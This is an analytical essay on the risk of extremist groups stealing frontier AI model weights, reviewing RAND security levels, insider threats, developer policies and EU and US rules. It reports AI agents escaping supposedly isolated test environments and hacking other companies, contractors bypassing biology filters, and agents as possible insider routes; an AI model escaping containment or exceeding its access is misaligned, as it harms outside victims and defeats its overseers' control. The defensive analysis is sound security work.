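Extremists have achieved less in hacking. A team of Islamic State supporters defaced websites and stole data in 2016 and 2017. According to Yeo, it is still largely true that no terrorists are known to have caused physical destruction through a cyberattack.

The people in these cases used models they could already get. Tech Against Terrorism argues that terrorists have always preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, running on private hardware, suits them almost perfectly. This seems right for small models, but the largest ones need servers and skills that most extremists don't have. The past preference for simple technology is also weaker evidence about a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which built a nerve gas factory when simpler weapons were available.

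### Whether a few months' lead is worth stealing

If open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, stealing a model's weights gains a group only that much time, at great expense and risk. Copying the weights over a capped connection could use up much of that time. The group could instead wait for a comparable open-weight model at no cost. Aum worked on its weapons for about five years, and a group that patient could easily wait another six months.

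A short lead over open-weight models matters more when a model crosses a capability threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Until an open-weight model can do the same, the group's substitutes for theft may not provide the help it needs. If the gap of four to seven months also applied to biology, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. These dates are a guess, because AISI measured only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

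A patient group will get that ability eventually, so the delay is valuable mainly if defenders use it. AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. A theft would shorten it. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months, so losing that time could seriously weaken defences against hacking. Defences against disease, such as new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders, often take years, so losing a few months would matter less.

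The measured gap may also understate how far open-weight models lag behind models that developers withhold from the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to train other models on the answers of Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it attributes to the public's lack of access. Developers of open-weight models may therefore take longer to catch up with those two. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. On Epoch AI's measure, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, had roughly reached the level of the best closed models of early 2026, so it had not yet caught up with either of the April models.

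Freedom from monitoring is a weaker reason to steal a model, because a group can also avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Theft offers a unique advantage only to a group that needs both secrecy and frontier capability. For most extremists, the marginal risk of theft is therefore small at present. It is larger for a funded group with scientists or skilled hackers, and largest when a developer's model is much better than any available for download.

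### The case for publishing weights

If open-weight models are the more likely tool for extremists, one response would be to stop companies from publishing them. Many in the industry oppose that. On 24 July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Google and OpenAI soon joined them, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

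The signatories accept that open weights carry real risks. In the text Microsoft published, they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks, and that more people can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. They add that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

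The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face supports the point about defenders. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, disagrees that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. OpenAI had signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably make threats grow much faster. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

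The signatories' argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. A company that uses an open-weight model to find a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, but a hospital with the same model as a terrorist still has to wait for a vaccine. Open-weight developers can also delay release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but that delay is short compared with a gap of several months.

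Restricting open weights would also make closed ones more attractive to steal. Existing downloads would remain in circulation but fall further behind closed models every year, so a stolen frontier model would offer a larger and longer-lasting advantage. A government that stopped new releases would therefore need laboratories to guard their weights better.

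## Security controls that could stop a non-state group

A developer needs roughly the protections of SL3 to keep its weights from a well-resourced extremist group. RAND's 2024 study lists about 40 measures for this level, on top of the ordinary good practice of SL1 and SL2. Most of them follow from two ideas. A developer should keep as few copies of the weights as possible and limit the people and programs that come into contact with them, so that attackers have fewer targets. It should also assume that some attackers are already inside, because they work there, have stolen an employee's login or know of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

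| Control | What SL3 requires | Attack it mainly blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | A few managed copies, on machines with no less secure uses | Finding a forgotten or poorly guarded copy |
| Narrow interfaces | Staff use the model through software designed to make copying the file hard | Copying by an employee, or by someone with an employee's login |
| Approval by several people | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including an executive, approve any new full copy | A lone insider, whether a believer, bribed or threatened |
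| Anomaly detection | Software and staff look for unusual traffic, questions and connections | Slow copying, and distillation spread over many accounts |
| Supply-chain checks | Suppliers with access to sensitive material match the developer's own security | Entry through a contractor or through tampered software |
| Physical security | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints protect the servers; guards search for intruders and planted devices | Planted devices and small break-ins |
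| Outside red teams | Skilled outsiders attack the system, with its code and an employee's login to help them | Weaknesses the developer has missed |
| Two independent layers | Each layer should hold even if the other fails completely | A single undiscovered flaw |

These controls depend on one another. A narrow interface does not protect the weights if a second copy sits on a researcher's laptop, and Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that this still sometimes happened. The people who reached Claude Mythos Preview and the startup that entered Anthropic's business systems both seem to have got in through other companies, so small groups already use weak suppliers as a way in.

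### Letting staff use a model they can't copy

Researchers have to train, test and study a model. The easiest way to let them do this is to give their programs direct access to the weights, but a program that can read the weights can also copy them. RAND recommends that every authorised user go through one of three kinds of interface.

One control is to give access to the model only through functions that the security team has checked. A public service, for example, accepts text and returns text. A researcher who wants to train the model further can send in data and corrections and get back results without seeing the weights. The checking takes skill because harmless-looking functions can be abused. If a function returns a single weight, an attacker could call it a trillion times and copy a trillion weights.

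The second lets a researcher run any code on the server but limits how much data can leave it. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 167 years to remove the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example, or about ten years after compressing it sixteenfold. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the compressed copy in two and a half months. Together, the quotas would allow 600 gigabytes out a year, far more than the total limit RAND suggests, which is 1% of the weights. Individual quotas work well against a lone believer, but stopping an intruder who has taken over many accounts also requires a strict limit on the total.

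The third is a locked room where engineers can do whatever they like with the weights on a computer that has no outside connections. They can't bring in phones or storage devices, so they can take out only what they remember or write down. This gives researchers the most freedom, but it costs more and is hard to provide for a large staff.

According to RAND, many existing workflows fit none of the three, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings. To reach SL3, a developer therefore has to rebuild some of its researchers' tools as well as buy security products.

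### Approval, detection and independent layers

Requiring two people to approve a sensitive change stops a single insider only if nobody can get around the rule. RAND warns about systems with a command to force a change through, and about files that staff can alter without using the approval tool. An intruder with two stolen logins can also pose as both people. At SL4, RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so that someone who proposes and approves a malicious change overnight still has to get it past colleagues the next morning.

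A thief who spreads questions over hundreds of short sessions may look normal in each one, so RAND recommends anomaly detection software that adds up each user's activity and looks for patterns across all users. Staff also compare important programs with a protected reference copy to check for tampering. Some developers might plant a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it, though RAND reports that many experts think such decoys don't work.

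Independent layers limit the damage when one of these defences fails. If two layers each have a 10% chance of failing against a particular attack, and the failures are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the time. Two products that rely on the same login system aren't independent, because one stolen login could defeat both. RAND has testers attack each layer separately and counts the whole system as failed if either layer fails.

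### Insiders: access, vetting and help under threat

RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. In the earlier example of a laboratory where 1,000 people can reach the weights, the chance that one of them would try to kill everyone was one in 10,000. With 20 people, it falls to one in 500,000. A group would also have fewer people it could try to bribe. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that access had to fall to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

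At SL3, every employee gets a background check, and those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. The developer also tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, to deter theft. Like a watermark, this is less likely to deter people who expect to die.

Colleagues may notice what screening misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure excludes people who were never caught, but it suggests that an easy way to report concerns is worth having. Staff need to be able to report concerns without going through their own manager, and at SL4 RAND recommends that they know how to report outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved.

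Employees who are being threatened need different measures from those suspected of wrongdoing. RAND's experts thought OC3 attackers would probably succeed at extortion, but the study's SL3 measures for staff include little more than training to recognise and report an approach. Protection for people who handle sensitive material appears only at SL5. This order seems wrong for defending against violent extremists, because a group can threaten someone with almost no resources and no state support.

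A developer could offer blackmailed employees some help early and at little cost. An employee with an embarrassing secret will hide a blackmail attempt if they might lose their job by reporting it, so the company has to promise not to punish them. It could then offer legal advice, contact with the police and somewhere safe to stay. Suspending the employee's access to the weights while keeping them on full pay would also help, since the blackmailer would no longer have any reason to pursue them. Limiting access to 20 people makes this easier to afford, but it also makes each of them more valuable to a blackmailer who finds out who they are.

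### How far an employer can screen for extremist belief

Governments have long experience judging whom to trust with secrets. RAND explains that the American guidelines for security clearances cover loyalty, honesty, judgement and reliability. Officials must consider the whole person, and no single issue automatically rules anyone out. A company can copy this approach, but it lacks the government's records and powers, and employment law limits what it can do.

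In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers from discriminating by religion. A laboratory that rejected every applicant who expects the end of the world would probably break the law, and it would also reject a large part of the population. Federal law gives much less protection to political opinions in private companies, but California, where several leading developers are based, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. Most private US employers also can't give applicants lie-detector tests. British law protects philosophical as well as religious beliefs, except those that tribunals find incompatible with human dignity or other people's fundamental rights.

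Even a lawful test of belief would work badly, because the people it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who want to kill everyone and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. At a laboratory with 1,000 employees, it would flag about ten innocent people. Some of them might want humanity to die out peacefully, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement does. If one person in ten million wants to kill everyone, the test would detect such a person at about one in 11,000 laboratories of that size.

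Conduct is a better basis for a decision, in law and in practice. Threats, violence, help for a terrorist group, lies in an application and repeated attempts to open files that a job doesn't require all give some indication of what a person might do. Short of dismissal, the employer can deny someone access to the weights while it investigates a concern, provided it gives reasons and allows an appeal.

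### Lessons from nuclear sites and biological laboratories

Nuclear sites have faced both sabotage and extremist staff. In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, causing enormous damage. Investigators suspected an insider but couldn't identify one. A contractor who had passed a security check and worked in sensitive parts of the plant had left in 2012 to fight with jihadists in Syria. He can't have sabotaged the turbine two years later, but his case shows that a violent extremist can pass vetting, or that a vetted worker can become one later.

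The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so the case never went to trial. A panel of behavioural experts later found that his long psychiatric history should have kept him out of the job, and that the Army could have discovered it.

Both cases are reasons to monitor how people behave after they are hired. At SL4, RAND recommends that people with direct access to weights be covered by a programme that matches the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors and doctors keep assessing these nuclear workers and can take them off sensitive duties immediately. Nuclear weapons work also follows a two-person rule, so nobody is alone with a weapon.

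AI laboratories have one security advantage over biological ones, which is the size of what they need to protect. A scientist can take an invisible speck of bacteria and grow more at home without visibly changing the original sample. A weight file is just as easy to duplicate, but it is too big to remove unnoticed if the developer logs every access and limits outgoing bandwidth.

Security rules also need someone to enforce them. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries get companies to comply with security standards, and identified leadership as one of four foundations of an effective system. Reporting a colleague is socially risky, and few employees will do it if their managers treat security as a nuisance.

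### RAND's 2026 framework for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 controls meant to protect weights from organised cybercriminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

The biggest change from 2024 is that the new controls adapt NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that US federal agencies use. Many security teams and auditors already know it, so a customer or regulator could ask a developer which of the 262 controls it has in place. RAND insisted that its 2024 benchmarks were not a standard and were only for estimating which attackers a set of measures might stop. For SL3, it referred developers to NIST SP 800-171, a much shorter list of requirements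 for government contractors.

The count of 31 vectors is surprisingly high. In 2024, RAND estimated that OC3 attackers had a better than 60% chance of succeeding with only 13 of its 38 vectors, and a better than 20% chance with 29. The 2026 framework must therefore use a different list, a looser definition of "high feasibility" or a higher estimate of attackers' capabilities. The last explanation would fit recent break-ins by small teams with AI tools, but the count alone isn't enough to confirm it.

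Developers can build on existing work. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, matches government rules on insiders to an earlier edition of the same NIST catalogue. NIST proposed its own adaptations for AI systems in August 2025 and was still collecting comments on draft material in early 2026.

The estimate of six to 12 months describes what a developer could do, and a company that has to rebuild its research tools may well take longer. The number of controls in place can also be misleading, because a developer with 261 of the 262 could still have its weights stolen if the missing control leaves a copy unguarded.

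### When a state's theft makes SL4 and SL5 matter

RAND designed SL4 and SL5 to stop states, and few extremist groups could carry out the attacks these levels are meant to prevent. The levels still matter here because a group could obtain a model from a state that has stolen it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under SL3 an extremist group has a 1% chance of stealing a model directly over several years, while foreign states have a 50% chance. If a state's copy then has a 5% chance of leaking to the group, the group has a 2.5% chance of getting the model that way, more than double its chance of stealing it directly.

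States have lost control of dangerous software. The US National Security Agency reportedly discovered the Windows flaw behind an attack tool called EternalBlue and kept it secret for years. The tool leaked in 2017, and within weeks other attackers used it in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A state would probably guard a frontier model closely too, but the original developer would have no control over the state's laboratories, contractors or employees.

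SL4 requires weights to be kept only in setups that are physically separate from the outside world. Every connection to these setups passes through specialised hardware that is too simple to run an attacker's programs, and guards and electronic systems prevent even two people acting together from entering without approval. The security team grows from at least two dozen people to about 100, and the number of independent security layers rises from two to four. SL5 has eight layers, and its network is completely isolated except for copies of the weights in production use.

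Confidential computing is the part of SL4 that RAND's experts agreed on most. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit between machines, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts and uses the weights in a sealed area of the hardware that the machine's other software can't read. RAND wants the decryption key to be created in that area and never leave it, and the area to run only approved code that outputs nothing except the model's answers. It also wants protection against someone with physical access to the chip.

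That last requirement would be especially useful against people who don't expect to survive a raid. They might fight their way to a server and get it out of the building, but they would have only an encrypted file. They could still force an employee to use the model for them while they held the building, so the guards would still be necessary.

RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap remained two years later, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection. An attacker might also combine several individually permitted operations into one that leaks the weights, a problem that remains unsolved. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so developers have to ask for them long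 before they buy the chips.

*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), supports work on this kind of hardware. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society were asked to rank possible projects for the agenda. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module to hold the weights ranked eighth. The module, similar to the devices banks use to hold secret keys, would let a developer run the model but would have no function for reading the weights out. Some of the agenda's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from several recommendations. The conflicts of interest they disclose mostly concern testing, auditing and standards, so there is less reason to doubt the agenda's support for hardware.

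### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wrote the *SL5 Standard*. Its members include security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of a decision. The first draft, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to arrange.

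Thiergart and colleagues propose putting a laboratory's development work on a network with no outside connections. The most sensitive models would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each enclave housed in a single building. Every program would have to pass tests and receive a digital signature before running in an enclave. Transfers too large for the enclave's capped connection would travel on encrypted drives. Experiments, including those written by AI models, would run elsewhere on the network.

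The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one Americans complete for a security clearance, and those at the top two levels are also interviewed. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure zones unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Employees are rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Both intervals are longer than the six months RAND suggests for SL3, though people at the highest level also work under intensive monitoring.

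Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether a private company can vet people well enough, and say that laboratories may need help from the government. They are mainly concerned about foreign spies, whose cover stories have professional support. A lone extremist lacks that support, but may have no criminal record, foreign contacts or debts for vetting to find. Better vetting would help less against that person than the rule that nobody is alone with the weights.

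A network without outside connections can't serve the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a partial solution, an SL5 data centre that only runs finished models. The centre would use data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND says developers could build one today with proven technology, though in 2024 it said SL5 was not yet possible. Because the software would be fixed and connections limited, RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be much better suited to a model that a developer considers too dangerous for general release than to a popular chatbot.

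### What strict security costs researchers

Security can slow a laboratory down. At SL3, staff must wait for a security review before taking sensitive actions, researchers lose some familiar tools, and the security team must include at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. A company with 3,000 employees would need 150 security staff. Developers compete over a lead of a few months, so a delay of even a few weeks is a real setback.

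Higher security levels place much heavier burdens on AI developers. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force and has an incentive to make its goal sound achievable, but he says that American clearances take too long for the AI industry and that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. According to the draft standard itself, its rules might also make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

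The objection is weaker when the goal is to keep out extremist groups, because most of the expensive measures are aimed at states. RAND's experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. A good interface can also reduce the conflict between security and speed by letting researchers run experiments without being among the few people with direct access to the weights.

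A company still has a financial reason to spend too little on security. It bears the whole loss when security slows its research, but most of the victims of an attack with a stolen model would be outsiders. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

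### Whether SL3 can keep up with attackers who use AI

RAND chose the SL3 measures with the attackers of 2024 in mind. Since then, AI has become much better at finding software flaws. Thiergart mentions that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. RAND warns that defending against an attacker with two such flaws is very different from defending against one with 50. In 2024, it expected only states to have large numbers of these flaws.

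With more flaws, each layer of defence would fail more often. If AI raised the chance of beating a layer from 10% to 30%, two independent layers would fail together 9% of the time instead of 1%. Four layers would bring that down to 0.8%. A developer might need the four layers of SL4 to get the protection that two were supposed to provide, even though the attackers were still criminals or extremists.

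Some of the 2024 measures already look too slow. RAND allows up to seven days to install critical updates on the systems that serve a model. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks suggest that waiting a week after a fix comes out may give a small group enough time to attack.

Other measures should last much longer because they don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Even with better software, an attacker can't send data through a cable faster than its hardware allows, steal a copy that doesn't exist or get the weights through an employee who has no access to them. Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for flaws, and they can see the code and start before the attacker does. Developers should update the 2024 list to give higher priority to physical limits and to keeping few copies and giving few people access, and lower priority to repairing software in time.

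The limits on people also need updating. RAND counts employees, but many now hand work to AI agents that may be able to use their permissions. Twenty people who can copy the weights might have hundreds of agents between them, and an outsider who tricked one agent would not need to bribe or threaten anyone. The draft SL5 standard lists AI models as a possible insider threat but leaves specific measures against them to later versions. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked rules for what agents may do third in importance, one place above confidential computing. Until such rules exist, a simple precaution would be to deny all agents permission to copy weights or approve a copy.

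## The security laboratories have in place and the rules they are under

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal gangs, insiders and well-resourced terrorist organisations. Reuters could not verify the claim. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to Daily Sabah. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem, a reply that does not dispute the rating.

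Nobody has published the security assessments behind the story, so outsiders can't check who carried them out or which protections were missing. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Her main concern was China, but the same shortfall matters for defending against extremists.

### The difference between SL3 and just below it

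Gupta writes that the companies' protections can probably deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers. This follows if the companies are at SL3. If they are just below it, whether it follows depends on which protections they lack.

Two laboratories could both fairly be described as just below SL3 and still differ greatly in their risk of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 5% chance of stealing the weights from a laboratory that fully meets SL3. Another laboratory lacks one control, which leaves a poorly guarded copy of the weights on a test server. If half of all groups would find the copy, and 40% of those would manage to steal it, the group's overall chance against this laboratory is about 24%. If the missing control were a late training course instead, the chance would stay close to 5%.

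A single security level can also understate how well a company is protected. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 but says some of their controls go further. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its machines, which RAND asks for at SL4. It also limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit in its network, whereas SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

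Meeting RAND's 2024 measures for SL3 may protect a laboratory less now than it did then. According to the same essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The RAND measures allow up to seven days for some critical updates.

Laboratories have improved their security more slowly than RAND thought they could. In May 2024, RAND (2024) listed seven measures for laboratories to prioritise. It said that none was widely in place and that developers could achieve all of them within a year. Two and a half years later, two of the richest developers reportedly still fall short of SL3 or only just meet it.

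### What Anthropic promises about terrorists and insiders

ASL-3, the security standard that Anthropic put in place in 2025, covers terrorist organisations but excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as states that target the company specifically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explains that the company expected testing to show that the model would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That reasoning is sound for a state that already has weapons scientists. It is weaker for a rich apocalyptic cult, which might lack such scientists.

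The policy uses the term "sophisticated" insiders for the employees whom the standard leaves out, which is misleading because the definition depends on access to the systems that process the weights, not on skill. An unskilled extremist with that access is therefore a sophisticated insider. The standard does cover insiders without that access, however skilled, and the policy classes them as "basic".

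Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called the revision minor, but it is significant for the threat from extremists because an extremist who already has access to the weights is among the few people who could take them without outside help.

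Despite the exclusion, Anthropic has planned measures against such people. Its plans from October 2024 include temporary access to the weights, with a written justification and a colleague's approval each time, and a programme that encourages staff to report worrying behaviour. They also include fake weights to catch intruders and sweeps of the offices for listening devices. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, though it said that many of the measures were already in place. It doesn't promise that they will stop an employee with access, and according to Gupta, it acknowledged in August 2026 that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders.

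### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The 2025 version still had similar consequences. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 or find an equivalent stopgap, it would delete the model's weights and would not train a more capable model until the security was ready.

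In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic now recommends stronger security, roughly SL4, for the industry, but says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

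That argument is reasonable for decisions about whether to build a model but weaker for security, because a developer that guards its weights better doesn't make other developers' weights easier to steal. The real problem is that if SL4 measures slow a company's researchers, the company may lose its lead to a rival with weaker security, and thieves could then steal the rival's model instead.

The new policy ties SL4 to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic has in mind an attacking team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Aum Shinrikyo was far richer but slightly less educated. For models that help only with known weapons, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that stealing the weights wouldn't make individuals or relatively small teams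 much more dangerous. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to RAND's description of SL2. A developer could take those precautions and still be exposed to a group that spent months planning a theft.

Anthropic publishes its specific security goals in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and removes some details so that attackers don't learn about its current protections. All full-time employees get the complete version. This helps staff hold the company to its goals, but an extremist on the staff could also read the removed details.

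### What the other developers promise

OpenAI ties security to what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that has reached or is expected to reach "Critical" capability in certain areas needs additional protection during development, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this principle but finds the details of the added protection vague or missing. *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk*, a news report, lists the company's defences as access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. These are the right categories, but an outsider can't tell from them which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

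Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, so its recommendations are the easiest to compare. Its framework of September 2025 recommends security in line with SL2 for a model that could help people with few or moderate resources cause mass harm with biological or chemical weapons. It reserves SL3 and SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research. For protection against extremists this order is the wrong way round, because they have more use for a model that can advise on weapons than for one that can automate research. The order makes sense if the main fear is that a rival state will steal a way to build better models. Google's actual security may well be stronger than the minimum it recommends.

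| Developer | Stated aim for weight security | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop most attackers, including terrorist organisations | Employees with access to the weights |
| OpenAI | Extra protection for models with Critical capability | Which attackers the protection should stop |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that help with weapons | Well-funded groups, which SL2 is not meant to stop |
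| Meta | Prevent theft as far as is technically and commercially practical | How much cost would be too much |
| xAI | Make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors" | How anyone would test this |

xAI's aim fits the extremist threat best, because it names non-state actors and has no stated exception for rich ones. But "extremely difficult" could describe a laboratory at SL2 or at SL4. Meta's 2025 framework has a different weakness, since a commercial limit on security gives the company a reason to stop when the measures start to slow its researchers.

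In December 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit that later tested GLM-5.2, published an evaluation of safety frameworks from 12 companies. It scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the results ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores cover all of a company's risk management, so they don't measure the strength of its security. Most companies had committed to little that an outsider could check. Few had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said which model abilities would make them stop development.

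### Models that never leave the laboratory

The promises mostly concern models that a company plans to sell, but an extremist might prefer to steal one kept for internal use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds of internal model that carry extra risk. They include the versions without refusals that staff use for testing, and models given additional training in a dangerous subject, such as biology, to show how much more dangerous a hostile user could make them. A thief who took one of these would not have to remove the refusals or add the dangerous knowledge.

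Such models can fall outside the usual rules, because a company may never assess a variant made for one small experiment. The essay recommends that companies keep a full list of their internal models, assess the risk of each, and guard the riskier ones well enough to stop OC4 attackers. This would cost much less than protecting everything at that level, and fewer researchers would have to work under the strictest controls. The approach depends on the list being complete, though, and a forgotten copy on a researcher's machine is likely to be left off.

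### What escaped agents showed about isolation

In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The incidents show that an isolated network is secure only if it is configured correctly, and that a laboratory may not notice a failure for months.

The delay in detection matters most for weight theft. A letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, states that the company's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. These were test environments, and Anthropic probably watches the machines that hold its weights more closely. But a similar delay there would last several times longer than the 12-day theft in the earlier example.

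Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents to a setup mistake in an outside contractor's test environment. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training and later said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

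Contractors exposed another gap in monitoring. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, says that a few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, but two weeks with an unfiltered model might have been enough for someone who wanted help with a biological weapon.

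### European rules

Laws now cover some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. GovAI notes that the rules in the European Union, California and New York build on company frameworks such as Anthropic's.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which sets out what this involves. Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it will defend against, including insiders and outside non-state attackers. METR (2025), an organisation that tests frontier models, points out that signatories also commit to a framework that goes beyond existing best practice.

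The Code makes no general exception for insiders who can reach the weights. Anthropic signed it, so the European Commission's AI Office could reasonably ask how the company's exclusion of such insiders fits its security goal. OpenAI and Google also signed, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

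Signatories must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This rule is based on marginal risk, but a model can be less capable overall and still better at one dangerous task, so regulators should interpret the exemption narrowly.

### American rules

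California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and insiders. The law sets no minimum standard for this protection, so a developer that promises to stop terrorist organisations, as Anthropic did, takes on a greater legal risk than one that promises "appropriate" security. This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, a weakness SaferAI had already found in them.

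SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. An extremist group could steal a model and spend a year preparing an attack without the law requiring the developer to report the theft. Anthropic (2026) proposed a better definition in its June framework for federal regulation, under which any unauthorised copying of the weights would count, even if no one was hurt. Police and suppliers of dangerous materials need the warning before an attack, while they can still act on it.

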